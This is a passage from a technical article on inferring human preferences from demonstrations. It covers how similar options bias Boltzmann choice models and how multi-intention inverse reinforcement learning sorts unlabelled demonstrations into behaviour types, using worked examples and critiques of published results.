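The problem follows from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. Pitis shows that, with three or more options, the exponential formula is the only one that satisfies this property if the ratio depends only on the difference in reward and better options get higher probabilities. An engineer who keeps the formula will therefore still have the problem, unless they change what counts as an option.

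*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses an alternative family, random-utility models, in which a person's passing whims add a random amount to the value of each option and the person picks the highest total. If the amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives the Boltzmann model again. Three paths on the right then have three separate chances of a boost, though a whim to go right would probably boost all three together.

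Near-copies of a path are unavoidable, because an arm can always pass the glass a millimetre further out. Open space on one side of the table allows many more near-copies than a narrow gap on the other.

#### The LESS correction

Bobu and colleagues propose a model called LESS, for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each path's Boltzmann score by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

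*p*(*x*) ∝ exp(*R*(*x*)) / Σ *s*(*x*, *y*)

Here *R*(*x*) is the reward of path *x*, and the sum runs over all available paths *y*, including *x* itself. The similarity *s*(*x*, *y*) is greatest when the two paths have the same features and falls towards zero as their features diverge. Three nearly identical paths on the right each have a total similarity of about 3 (if we set the maximum of *s* to 1), so together they count as one option and left keeps its 50%.

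They tested this in an online study. One group saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and had to choose a path, with two equally short and symmetrical routes around the obstacle. In this group, 47.5% chose left. A second group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, which had the same length and number of turns as the original one. Here 41% chose left:

| | Share choosing left after the addition |
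|---|---|
| Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

Both predictions start from the first group's choices rather than an even split, because that group may have had a slight preference for one side. Its odds of going left rather than right were 0.475 / 0.525, or 0.905. With three equally attractive paths on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that 0.905 / (0.905 + 3), or 23%, will go left.

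The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But the groups were small, with 40 and 37 people, and the test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact. If the true share in the first situation were 60%, which is possible with 40 people, the Boltzmann model would predict 33% in the second. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. Bobu and colleagues suspect that people cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle.

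The result may lie between the two models' predictions. Pitis describes an older remedy, the nested logit model, in which a person chooses a group of similar options and then one option within it. A parameter sets how much each extra option adds to a group's appeal, and the model can match any share between the Boltzmann and LESS predictions. A setting about a quarter of the way from LESS to Boltzmann would give 41%, but we can't tell from one observation whether this setting is right for other scenes.

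#### Similar in route or similar in reward

Anyone using LESS must decide what makes paths similar. If the only features are length and distance from the glass, the wide paths on the left and right are identical. LESS would then count them as copies, and adding two paths on the right would again reduce the probability of going left to 25%. The 47.5% prediction assumes that the similarity measure includes which side a path takes.

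Bobu and colleagues allow for this by letting similarity depend on features that don't affect the reward, or on the whole trajectory. A model of human choice may therefore need to account for which route a path takes, even if the person has no preference between routes. Kretzschmar and colleagues' model has much the same benefit because it chooses a homotopy class first. Adding near-copies of a path on the right doesn't change the probability of going right, as long as the features of the class stay the same.

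### How miscounted options distort inferred preferences

To infer preferences, a machine estimates how probable the demonstrated path would be under each possible reward function. This probability depends on the available alternatives, so miscounting them changes what the machine learns.

Take the careful person and the hurried person again, and suppose the machine starts out thinking that a new user is equally likely to be either. To keep the example small, all paths go left, and *β* is again 0.1. The careful person prefers the wide path by 22 points, and the hurried person prefers the close path by 3.5. The Boltzmann model gives these results after one demonstration:

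| Available paths | Probability of "careful" after a wide path | Probability of "hurried" after a close path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wide, 1 close | 69% | 85% |
| 1 wide, 10 nearly identical close ones | 88% | 64% |

The user's behaviour is the same in both rows. When there are many close paths, the machine becomes too confident after seeing a wide one, because a hurried person would have had many close paths to choose from. After seeing a close path, it learns too little, because even a hurried person had only a small chance of choosing that particular path. Bobu and colleagues call these errors over-learning and under-learning. LESS gives roughly the first row's results in both cases, because it counts the ten close paths as one.

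Simulations with known preferences tested the effect, using 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model of behaviour. LESS and the Boltzmann model each recovered the true preferences better than the other when the simulated people followed that model. The case for LESS therefore depends on how real people choose, and the main evidence on that is the online study.

In a further test, 12 people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug through tasks such as keeping the mug away from a laptop. A robot cannot list every possible path, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. Bobu and colleagues repeated the inference with ten different samples to see whether the conclusions agreed. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent results when the samples contained 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. The test measured consistency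 rather than accuracy because nobody knew the participants' true reward functions.

The same problem affects reward functions learned from comparisons of text. Procaccia and colleagues used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original descriptions, the standard learning method gave romance the highest reward. After they added near-copies of some descriptions, it gave art the highest reward, although the simulated people had not changed. Their remedy resembles LESS in giving less weight to descriptions that have close neighbours. With it, the learned rewards stayed about the same when near-copies were added. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats this stability as a basic requirement for learning rewards from comparisons.

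Correcting for similar options does not solve the problem of combining demonstrations from different people. When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of all 12 participants, LESS's inferences became less consistent than the Boltzmann model's. They think this is because demonstrations with few similar alternatives dominate the Boltzmann inference, so the result stays the same whichever alternatives the robot samples. If those demonstrations came from people with unusual preferences, the robot would confidently infer that the whole group shared them.

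## How can unlabelled demonstrations be sorted into behaviour types?

A single reward function cannot describe a group in which some people want to stay close to the glass and others want to keep away from it. If every demonstration had a label such as "careful" or "hurried", an engineer could run IRL separately on the demonstrations with each label. Demonstrations rarely have such labels. An engineer who already knew the reward functions could label each demonstration by finding the function that explains it best, but learning the functions this way requires the labels. Multi-intention IRL estimates the labels and the reward functions together.

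### A mixture of reward functions

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) assumes that the demonstrations come from *K* behaviour types, each with its own reward function. Every reward function is a weighted sum of the same features, and type *j* has weights *θⱼ*. Type *j* accounts for a share *ρⱼ* of the demonstrations, and each demonstration follows one type from start to finish.

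Their model treats a demonstration as a series of choices. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*; *θ*) be the total reward a person can expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and carrying on from there, with later rewards discounted. The person then chooses according to the Boltzmann model:

*π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*) = exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*; *θ*)) / Σ exp(*βQ*(*s*, *a*′; *θ*)), where the sum runs over all actions *a*′

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fit the model with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with missing labels. EM starts from random weights and shares, then alternates between two steps.

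The expectation step holds the reward functions fixed and calculates *zᵢⱼ*, the probability that type *j* produced demonstration *i*:

*zᵢⱼ* = *ρⱼ* Π *π*(*a* | *s*; *θⱼ*) / Σₖ *ρₖ* Π *π*(*a* | *s*; *θₖ*)

Each product runs over all the states and actions in the demonstration.

The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and updates the types. With *N* demonstrations in total,

- *ρⱼ* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *zᵢⱼ*
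- *θⱼ* = the *θ* that maximises Σᵢ *zᵢⱼ* Σ ln *π*(*a* | *s*; *θ*), where the inner sum runs over demonstration *i*

The second update is ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL, except that it weights demonstration *i* by *zᵢⱼ*. Almost any IRL algorithm that accepts weighted data can therefore perform this update.

Because the expectation step multiplies probabilities over a whole demonstration, small differences compound. If one type makes each of 60 actions just 10% more probable than another type does, the odds in its favour are about 300 to 1. This helps separate the types if the model is right, but a small error repeated at every step also compounds and can give the wrong type an equally high probability.

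### Two types at the glass

In the earlier example, paths keep 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres from the glass, and each path's probability is proportional to exp(*wd*), where *d* is its distance from the glass and *w* is the weight on that distance. Suppose half the demonstrations are at 0.1 metres and half at 0.5, and there are two types with equal shares, whose weights start at +5 and −5 per metre.

Under the first type, the three paths have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Under the second type, the order is reversed. A demonstration at 0.5 metres therefore has a probability of 67% under the first type and 9% under the second, so the expectation step assigns it to the first type with probability 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09), or about 0.88. By symmetry, a demonstration at 0.1 metres belongs to the first type with probability 0.12.

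The maximisation step then refits the first type to a weighted dataset whose average distance is 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.45 metres. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the new weight has to match this average, which takes about 7.8, and the second type moves to −7.8. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

| | Weight of the first type | Probability that a 0.5 m demonstration belongs to it | Probability it gives the 0.3 m path |
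|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0.88 | 24% |
| After one refit | 7.8 | 0.96 | 17% |
| After two | 12.7 | 0.99 | 7% |
| After three | 21.9 | 0.9998 | 1% |

The groups separate because each step amplifies the result of the other. When demonstrations are assigned more to one group than the other, the groups' average distances move apart. This moves their weights apart, which makes the assignments more uneven. The weights must differ at the start. If both were zero, every demonstration would be split evenly, both refits would return zero, and nothing would change. But even a tiny difference grows by about half in each round at first.

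This growth depends on the data. Demonstrations at 0.1 and 0.5 metres, with none in between, are more spread out than any single weight predicts when the average is 0.3. If the demonstrations had fallen equally on all three paths, as they would for people who don't care about distance, the first refit would lower the weight from 5 to about 4.3. Later rounds would move both weights towards zero and the two types would become one, so fitting two reward functions doesn't by itself create two preferences.

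#### Why the weight never settles

Once the first type has only the 0.5-metre demonstrations, the probability it gives them is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.2*w*) + exp(−0.4*w*))

This likelihood rises with every increase in *w* and approaches 1 without reaching it, so no weight maximizes it. The data put no upper limit on the weight because nobody in this group ever chose a shorter distance. The weight reflects how consistently these people choose as well as how much they care about the glass, so an unbounded weight does not mean that they care infinitely about it.

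A prior on the weights stops the weight from growing indefinitely. With a normal prior centred on zero, the learner subtracts *w*²/(2*σ*²) from the log-likelihood, where *σ* is the prior's standard deviation. As *w* increases, this penalty keeps growing while the gain in likelihood shrinks. For ten demonstrations on each side and *σ* = 10, the weight settles at about 13. A different *σ* would give a different weight, so the prior determines much of the weight's size, and the demonstrations support its sign far better than its size.

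### Puddles and a highway

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle. One simulated expert walked to the goal and always avoided the puddles, while another ignored them. The dataset had five paths from the first expert and seven from the second. They allowed the program five types so that it would have more than the two it needed.

After ten rounds, the method had found two distinct policies and three copies of them. It assigned the unambiguous paths to the right expert. One path by the expert who ignored puddles could have come from either expert, and after the first round the estimated probability that the other expert had produced it was 0.3. Sorting has to leave such cases open, because someone who doesn't mind puddles will sometimes miss them by chance, just as a hurried person will sometimes pass far from the glass.

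The other test used a simulated three-lane highway with an off-road lane on each side. A person drove in four styles: avoiding both collisions and the off-road lanes, avoiding only collisions, hitting every car but staying on the road, and hitting every car without trying to stay on the road. The features were speed, collisions and off-road visits. The recordings lasted between ten seconds and two minutes, and the program could use up to six behaviour types.

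The learner was then given a new recording of the driver who avoided only collisions, inferred which types it probably belonged to, and drove accordingly. It earned more of that driver's reward than a learner that used only the new recording or one that pooled all the recordings as if a single person had made them. The comparison covers one of four driving styles, acted out by one person, so it illustrates the idea but gives little evidence of how well it works.

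### Good likelihood, wrong types

EM can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even when a much better one exists. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) show that this may not be detectable from the likelihood. They built a grid crossed by lanes of different terrain, such as water and grass, with three types of traveller who each preferred one terrain. They used 100 random versions of the problem, each with 100 demonstrations.

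They compared starting EM from random weights with a simple alternative, which adds up the features of each demonstration, groups the totals with *k*-means (a standard clustering method), and starts EM from those groups.

| | Random start | Start from feature clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until EM settled | 17.2 | 3.4 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 20.05 | 19.65 |
| Error in grouping (0 is perfect) | 0.13 | 0.03 |
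| Error in the learned rewards | 6.75 | 3.70 |

The likelihoods are nearly equal, but the rewards learned from random starts are almost twice as far from the true rewards. The better start did about as well as a learner that was given every traveller's type. Snoswell and colleagues also prove that their starting point is close to a solution when each type's typical demonstrations form a compact group in feature space, with clear gaps between the groups, and that the starting point's error shrinks exponentially as the gaps widen.

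In real data, behaviour types may overlap. In GPS records of taxis in Porto, the same procedure found that between 85% and 90% of drivers shared a preference for roads with higher speed limits, while the rest favoured eastern suburbs or avoided highways. Snoswell and colleagues say that these types overlap substantially. Nobody knows the drivers' true preferences, so the only check on the types is whether they seem sensible.

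### How many types are there?

EM needs the number of behaviour types, *K*, in advance. An extra type gives the model more freedom, so its best fit to the recordings cannot get worse, and fit alone is not enough to choose *K*. Snoswell and colleagues suggest penalising extra types with the Bayesian information criterion, testing the model on recordings it has not seen, or counting clusters in the features beforehand.

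Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, make the number part of what the learner infers. They use a Dirichlet-process mixture, a model with no upper limit on the number of groups. Its rule for reconsidering one of *M* demonstrations, before looking at the behaviour, is that the demonstration

- joins existing type *k* with probability *Mₖ* / (*M* − 1 + *α*), where *Mₖ* is the number of other demonstrations in that type;
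- starts a new type with probability *α* / (*M* − 1 + *α*).

The concentration parameter *α* sets how readily new types appear. Take 20 demonstrations at the glass, ten in each of two types, with *α* = 1. When the program reconsiders one of them, it proposes leaving it in its type with probability 9/20, moving it to the other with probability 10/20, and opening a new type with probability 1/20. For a new type, it draws a reward function from the prior. It then accepts the proposal with probability

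min{1, likelihood under the proposed reward / likelihood under the current reward}

The program is more likely to assign a demonstration to a type that already has many, but even a large type will soon lose demonstrations if its reward explains them badly. Between rounds of reassignment, the program adjusts the weights of each type's reward by small random steps that tend to improve the fit. A normal prior keeps the weights from growing too large.

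Choi and Kim tested this on another simulated highway, with three drivers and three recordings of each. They measured how much of a driver's true reward a policy would lose by following the learned reward:

| Method | Average number of types found | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| IRL on each recording separately | – | 0.52 |
| EM, at most 3 types | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, at most 6 types | 3.1 | 0.89 |
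| Dirichlet-process mixture | 3.1 | 0.36 |

The EM learner did worst when its limit on the number of types was exactly right. It often merged two drivers and could not recover, whereas with six slots a badly placed type could fall out of use. Both versions lost more reward than a learner that did no grouping. Sorting helps by pooling evidence from people who want the same thing, so a wrong sorting can lose more than the pooling gains.

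Choi and Kim also recorded four styles of play in a version of *Mario Bros*, with three games of each. One player was good at both collecting coins and killing enemies, one went only for coins, one went only for enemies, and one avoided both and ran for the finish. The mixture sorted the games into five types. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with those of the all-round player, which Choi and Kim count as its only mistake. It also split the enemy killer's games between two types, one with a reward of −1.00 for coins and the other with −0.42. It is hard to tell from three games whether these are two preferences or one preference expressed with varying consistency. EM used only three types and mixed up more of the players, even after 100 restarts.

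#### Learning the features as well

All these methods require someone to supply features whose weighted sum can express what people want. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. All types share the network's lower layers, which turn the measured features into more useful ones, and each type has its own small output layer. The program assigns demonstrations by Choi and Kim's rule, adds an output layer when a demonstration opens a new type, and removes the output layers of types that have no demonstrations left.

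In simulated grids where the reward depended on combinations of features, this method lost less reward than EM or Choi and Kim's mixture. Bighashdel and colleagues also varied the true number of types from one to six and compared their method with versions fixed at two or five. Assuming too few or too many types made the learned policies worse.

The engineer no longer has to choose *K* but does have to choose *α*. In the paper's tests with three true types, values of *α* between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced too few types and higher values too many. The expected number of types also grows with the dataset. With *α* = 1, and before the demonstrated behaviour is taken into account, the rule predicts about 3.6 types among 20 demonstrations and 7.5 among 1,000.

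### Latent codes

Another family of methods sorts the demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. These methods build on GAIL, which trains a policy against a classifier. InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) gives the policy an extra input, a code *c* drawn from *K* categories before each run.

The policy could simply ignore this code, as some latent-variable policies do. InfoGAIL therefore trains a second network to recover the code from the finished run *τ*. If *G*(*c* | *τ*) is the probability this network gives to the correct code, training tries to raise

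average of ln *G*(*c* | *τ*) + *H*(*c*)

where *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the codes, or ln *K* if they are equally common. The total can never exceed the information that the run carries about the code. It is zero if the network can only guess at chance level and ln *K* if it is always right. Runs with different codes must therefore look different, while the GAIL part of the training keeps them similar to what people demonstrated.

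Nothing in this objective refers to preferences. At the glass, two codes could come to stand for "left" and "right" or for "wide" and "close", and either result would satisfy the objective.

Ess-InfoGAIL, a successor from 2023, uses a few labelled demonstrations to tie the codes to the intended types and allows some types to be rarer than others, but it still needs *K* in advance. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) objects that these methods learn the groups and the rewards in a single process, so a failure in one spreads to the other. If the policy never learns to imitate one kind of behaviour, the codes cannot represent it either, and an engineer cannot easily tell from the result which part went wrong.

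### Grouping by similarity of movement

Mone and colleagues reverse the order. Their method, CoMI-IRL, first groups demonstrations that look alike and only then asks what reward explains each group.

The method first uses a transformer to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In contrastive training, the program passes each trajectory through the network twice, with different parts of the network switched off at random, which gives two slightly different embeddings. It then adjusts the network to make those two embeddings more similar to each other and less similar to the embeddings of other trajectories. It does the same with short segments, making the embeddings of segments from one trajectory more similar to each other and to the embedding of the whole trajectory. This stage uses no labels or rewards.

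Next, the program links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours to form a graph. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece is a group. Otherwise, a community-detection algorithm divides the graph into densely linked groups. The program chooses its settings by how stable the resulting groups are, so nobody has to specify the number of groups. Finally, an ordinary IRL algorithm learns one reward for each group.

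#### Results with the right and wrong number of types

Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. Each had three or six expert policies, trained for different goals such as running forwards, running backwards or standing still, and each policy supplied 100 demonstrations. The scores below measure how well the groups match the policies that produced the data, with 1 for a perfect match:

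| Robot | True number | Ess-InfoGAIL, 3 types | 6 types | 12 types | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL gets its best scores on every robot when it is given the right number of behaviour types, and on Hopper those scores equal CoMI-IRL's. Its scores fall sharply with the wrong number, but the test is harsh. To simulate too many types, Mone and colleagues copied the labelled examples and presented the copies as further types, so the labels trained the learner to separate identical behaviour.

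Some of the tasks are also easy. On Pusher and Hopper, plain *k*-means on the raw recordings scored 1.00 when given the correct number of clusters. The embedding helps most on Reacher and Walker, where *k*-means scored only 0.43 and 0.53 even with the correct number.

For four of the robots, the rewards CoMI-IRL learned were also closer to the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL's, even when Ess-InfoGAIL was given the right number of types. Reacher was the exception, for a reason that bears on whether groups of similar movements are behaviour types at all.

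### One person split in two, or two people merged

In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six, two for each target, because the elbow can bend either way. Bishop's networks averaged these two elbow positions into a straight arm.

The true reward depends only on how far the fingertip is from the target, not on the elbow's position. In the terms used for the glass, each target is one behaviour type with two modes, elbow-up and elbow-down, but CoMI-IRL treated each mode as a separate type. As a result, a reward trained only on elbow-up runs gives elbow-down runs low scores, although the expert had no preference between them.

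Mone and colleagues measured the damage with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they agree perfectly. The separate rewards averaged 0.71 from the truth, worse than Ess-InfoGAIL's 0.62 with six types. Combining the two rewards for each target, by scoring every movement with the higher of the two, reduced the distance to 0.54. This requires knowing which groups belong together, which the targets show in this benchmark but which the engineer is still trying to find out with people at a table.

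They regard the extra groups as an advantage, because the method reveals strategies that the labels left out and lets a user request a particular elbow position. The twelve groups are a fair description of the movements, but it would be a mistake to read them as twelve preferences.

Oversplitting also occurred when Mone and colleagues withheld some of the behaviours and added them later. CoMI-IRL ended up with four or five groups on each of the three robots that had three behaviour types.

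#### The same test at the glass

The opposite error is to merge people who share a route. This can happen with the careful and hurried people from the first example, who each pass on the left and right equally often. With *β* = 0.1, the careful person takes a wide path 90% of the time and the hurried person 41%. Suppose their runs scatter enough to fill the space between wide and close paths, so that sorting the recordings by movement separates only left from right.

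Each group then contains half of each person's runs, and about 66% of its paths are wide. IRL on either group finds the weight on distance that predicts 66%, which is about 1.1, but the two people's true weights are 2 and 0.5. The method therefore reports two types with the same preferences, although the two people differ in how much they care about distance and neither cares about the side.

Grouping by reward cannot make the first of these errors if the side is not among the features. A wide path on the left and a wide path on the right then have the same reward whatever the weights, so the expectation step must treat them alike. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that several policies can be optimal for one reward, so grouping people by intent differs from grouping them by behaviour.

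But grouping by reward doesn't necessarily separate the two people either. If each recording shows only whether one path was wide or close, a single reward with a weight of 1.1 predicts the 66% exactly, so adding a second type doesn't improve EM's fit. The types were easier to separate in the pattern at 0.1 and 0.5 metres because no single weight could explain everybody avoiding the middle.

Knowing who made each recording would help, whereas more recordings of the same kind would not. Ramponi and colleagues assume this is known and assign all of a demonstrator's recordings to a type together. The careful person is about 49 times as likely as the hurried one to take five wide paths in a row. Keeping each person's runs together also prevents an indifferent person from being split into two types, however the runs are compared. A demonstrator's identity is easy to note during recording and hard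 to reconstruct later.

The approaches can also be combined. Snoswell and colleagues first group demonstrations by behaviour, using the features that the reward depends on. EM can then move a demonstration to another group if it fits that group's reward better. CoMI-IRL, by contrast, fixes its groups before it learns any rewards.

### Intentions that change during a demonstration

So far, each demonstration has had a single type, but a person may hurry across the empty part of the table and become careful near the glass, or lose patience halfway. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) proposed dividing the observations into smaller groups, each with a simple reward, instead of searching for one complicated reward that explains them all.

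Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, extend EM to such cases with a method called PRISM. A small recurrent network reads the demonstration step by step and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. At step *i* it outputs a probability *fᵢₖ* for each intention *k*. The expectation step combines this with how well each intention explains the action:

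*P*(intention *k* at step *i*) = *fᵢₖ* *πₖ*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) / Σⱼ *fᵢⱼ* *πⱼ*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

This is the formula of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues applied to a single step, with the network's output in place of the fixed share *ρ*. The maximisation step refits each reward to the weighted steps and trains the network to predict the new probabilities. An optional penalty discourages rapid switching.

Earlier methods often assumed that the next intention depends only on the current one. To test whether a longer memory helps, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that heads for a goal but may give up after hitting barriers. The chance of giving up rose by 15 percentage points with each barrier, up to 90%. PRISM predicted held-out behaviour best, and its estimate of the current intention tracked the hidden count of barriers.

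PRISM's advantage was less clear in the rewards it learned. Its average error in the value of states was 5.60 for the intention to give up, compared with 6.74 for a method with only one reward. For the intention to reach the goal, the single-reward method had a lower error than PRISM (2.06 against 2.40), although according to the paper's text PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions.

#### Mice and robot arms

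Sheng and colleagues then used recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One location supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found one reward that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance, and a more diffuse one that Sheng and colleagues interpret as exploration. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for the best earlier method they tested. This is their most convincing result, because the first two intentions match events that an observer can check.

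Their third dataset, BridgeData V2, contains demonstrations by people operating robot arms by remote control. PRISM works only with a finite list of states and actions, so they sorted the camera images into 2,048 clusters and the movements into 32. With four intentions, PRISM divided the demonstrations into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making minor adjustments.

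The number of intentions was again a matter of judgement. Held-out log-likelihood kept improving with every intention they added:

| Number of intentions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | −0.87 | −0.76 | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.55 | −0.52 |
| Robot arms | −2.52 | −1.81 | −1.43 | −1.17 | −0.97 | −0.82 |

Testing on unseen recordings, a standard way to choose *K*, would therefore have favoured at least six. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the mice, partly to match earlier work. They chose four for the robot arms because with five or more, the segments became too short to name.

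Grasping and carrying are also probably not separate preferences, since somebody who wants a cup on a shelf has to do both and wants the same thing throughout. Likewise, a person who slows down beside the glass and speeds up after it may have a single reward that penalises speed near fragile objects. A model with switching intentions and a model with a single reward but richer features can predict the same recording, and their predictions differ only in a new scene, such as one with a second glass near the goal.

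Letting rewards change within a sequence has still been useful for prediction outside robotics. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) studied students' choices in a tutoring program, first using EM to sort whole sequences of decisions by reward, then using a method that also divides each sequence into stages with different rewards. The method with stages predicted decisions better than methods without them, both for the students and in three sets of hospital records. Students have an obvious reason to want different help as they learn the material during a session, but it is less clear why the reward would change while an arm carries a pepper shaker for a few seconds.

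## What did an experiment with careful, normal and aggressive users show?

A method that sorts unlabelled demonstrations is hard to check, because nobody knows the correct groups. Angelov and colleagues avoided this problem in their pepper shaker experiment by giving each demonstrator a type of user to act out (careful, normal or aggressive). Their model learns which paths each type would accept, rather than inferring a reward function or learning a single policy.

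### Learning from valid and invalid paths

The careful user avoids getting near any object, the normal user avoids only glasses, and the aggressive user avoids nothing and takes the shortest path. For each type of user, the training data had 10 paths in each of 20 scenes. Some paths followed the user's rule and others deliberately broke it. Each path had a label *v*, 1 for valid and 0 for invalid.

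The model describes a scene and a path with 17 numbers. An image encoder, which is a convolutional neural network, compresses a photo of the table from above into 15 of them. The other two are the position of a control point *c*, which sets the shape of a Bézier curve:

*B*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)²*a* + 2*t*(1 − *t*)*c* + *t*²*b*, for *t* from 0 to 1

The start *a* and goal *b* are always the same, so the control point *c* alone determines the path. The path bends towards *c* without reaching it. If the start and goal are a metre apart and *c* is 50 centimetres to the left of their midpoint, the path passes 25 centimetres to the left of the midpoint.

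A classifier for each type then takes all 17 numbers and estimates the probability *C* that the path is valid for that type. This avoids mode averaging because, if a glass stands midway, the classifier can give high probabilities to control points far to the left and far to the right, and low ones to those in between. Angelov and Ramamoorthy (2018), in *Learning from demonstration of trajectory preferences through causal modeling and inference*, had already found such a pattern with a simulated demonstrator. In a scene with a knife and a plate, the valid paths for a single programmed preference formed two clusters, one passing above the knife and the other below the plate.

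Training minimises a loss with three parts:

*α* × reconstruction error + *β* × KL(scene code ‖ standard normal) − *γ*[*v* ln *C* + (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *C*)]

- For the first part, a decoder tries to rebuild the photo from its 15 numbers, so the encoder has to preserve information about the objects.
- The second part keeps the 15 numbers close to a standard normal distribution, which encourages each of them to describe a separate property, such as an object's horizontal position. It applies only to the scene, so it does not suppress routes as the similar penalty in latent-variable policies can.
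- The third part penalises wrong predictions of validity. A valid path costs 0.11 if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives it 0.1. This error also adjusts the encoder, so the 15 numbers retain what matters for validity.

Angelov and colleagues chose *α*, *β* and *γ* by trial so that no part dominated the others.

### How accurate were the predictions?

Averaged over ten random selections of the training data, the model correctly predicted the validity of 72% of unseen paths when trained on one path per scene, and 99% when trained on nine. A classifier trained without the reconstruction part did worse with few training paths, but the difference almost disappeared as the number grew.

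The 72% accuracy from one path per scene may be no better than guessing. Elsewhere in the study, random paths had an average validity of 0.43 for the careful type, 0.62 for the normal type and 1.00 for the aggressive type. A program that always gave the more common answer for each type would be right about 57%, 62% and 100% of the time, or 73% on average. If the test paths resembled random ones and the reported accuracy averages the three types, the model learned very little from one path per scene. The 99% accuracy is far above 73%.

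The IRL baseline, which scored each point on the table and added up the scores along a path, needed much more data. But the paper does not say whether the baseline also learned from the invalid paths. According to *Learning from Failures* (2026), Shiarlis and colleagues showed in 2016 that IRL can learn from such paths, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference in data.

The evaluation measured whether the method could judge a path when it already knew the user's type, although the abstract describes the 99% as the rate at which the method identifies the type. Identifying the type is harder, because a path that keeps away from every object is valid for all three types. Suppose users of each type chose at random among the paths they accept, and a machine began by treating the three types as equally likely. Given the average validities above, one such path would make "careful" only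 47% likely, and five would make it 85% likely.

### Correcting an unsuitable path

The same classifier can adjust a path that a user would reject. With the scene and type fixed, the program calculates how *C* changes as the control point moves, and takes a small step in the direction that increases it:

*c* ← *c* + *η* ∂*C*/∂*c*, where *η* is the step size

The program repeats this 30 times. For a careful user, a path that starts slightly to one side of a glass should move further to that side, so the starting path decides the side and both sides remain possible. A path through the exact middle of the glass is difficult because *C* may rise equally in both directions, leaving no slope to follow.

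Angelov and colleagues tested the correction in scenes with objects that had not appeared in training. It produced a valid path 75% of the time for the careful type, 95% for the normal type and 100% for the aggressive type.

The 100% is weak evidence, because the aggressive type accepts practically every path and there was almost nothing to correct. The aggressive user is also supposed to want the shortest path, but the classifier accepts a long detour just as readily, because valid/invalid labels cannot express which of two valid paths someone prefers, as a reward function can.

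The 75% for the careful type is more informative, since fewer than half of random paths satisfy that type. Some failures could also come from the single control point. A curve with one control point stays on one side of the straight line from start to goal. If two glasses stand on that line, one behind the other, a person can pass both on the left, pass both on the right, or weave between them, starting on either side. The model can represent only the first two routes, so it would have no valid path in a scene where other objects block both.

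### Adding a glass to the scene

To find out which objects matter to each type of user, Angelov and colleagues pasted one extra object into the photo and measured how the average validity of random paths changed. They treated this as a causal intervention. In ordinary recordings, glasses and plates might often appear together, so detours would correlate with both. Adding each object separately shows which one affects the classifier's output.

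| Object added | Careful | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Glass | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Bowl | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Plate | 0.28 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Cutlery | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

For the normal type, a glass lowers average validity by 23%, while the other objects hardly change it. For the careful type, every object lowers it by 28% to 37%. The differences among objects for the careful type may only be due to their size, since a bowl blocks more paths than a fork.

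These results match the rules the demonstrators had to follow, which is good evidence that the method can recover a preference nobody wrote into the model. But the experimenters chose the types, so the study does not show that people naturally fall into these three groups, or that the method could find the groups without labels, which is the goal of multi-intention IRL.

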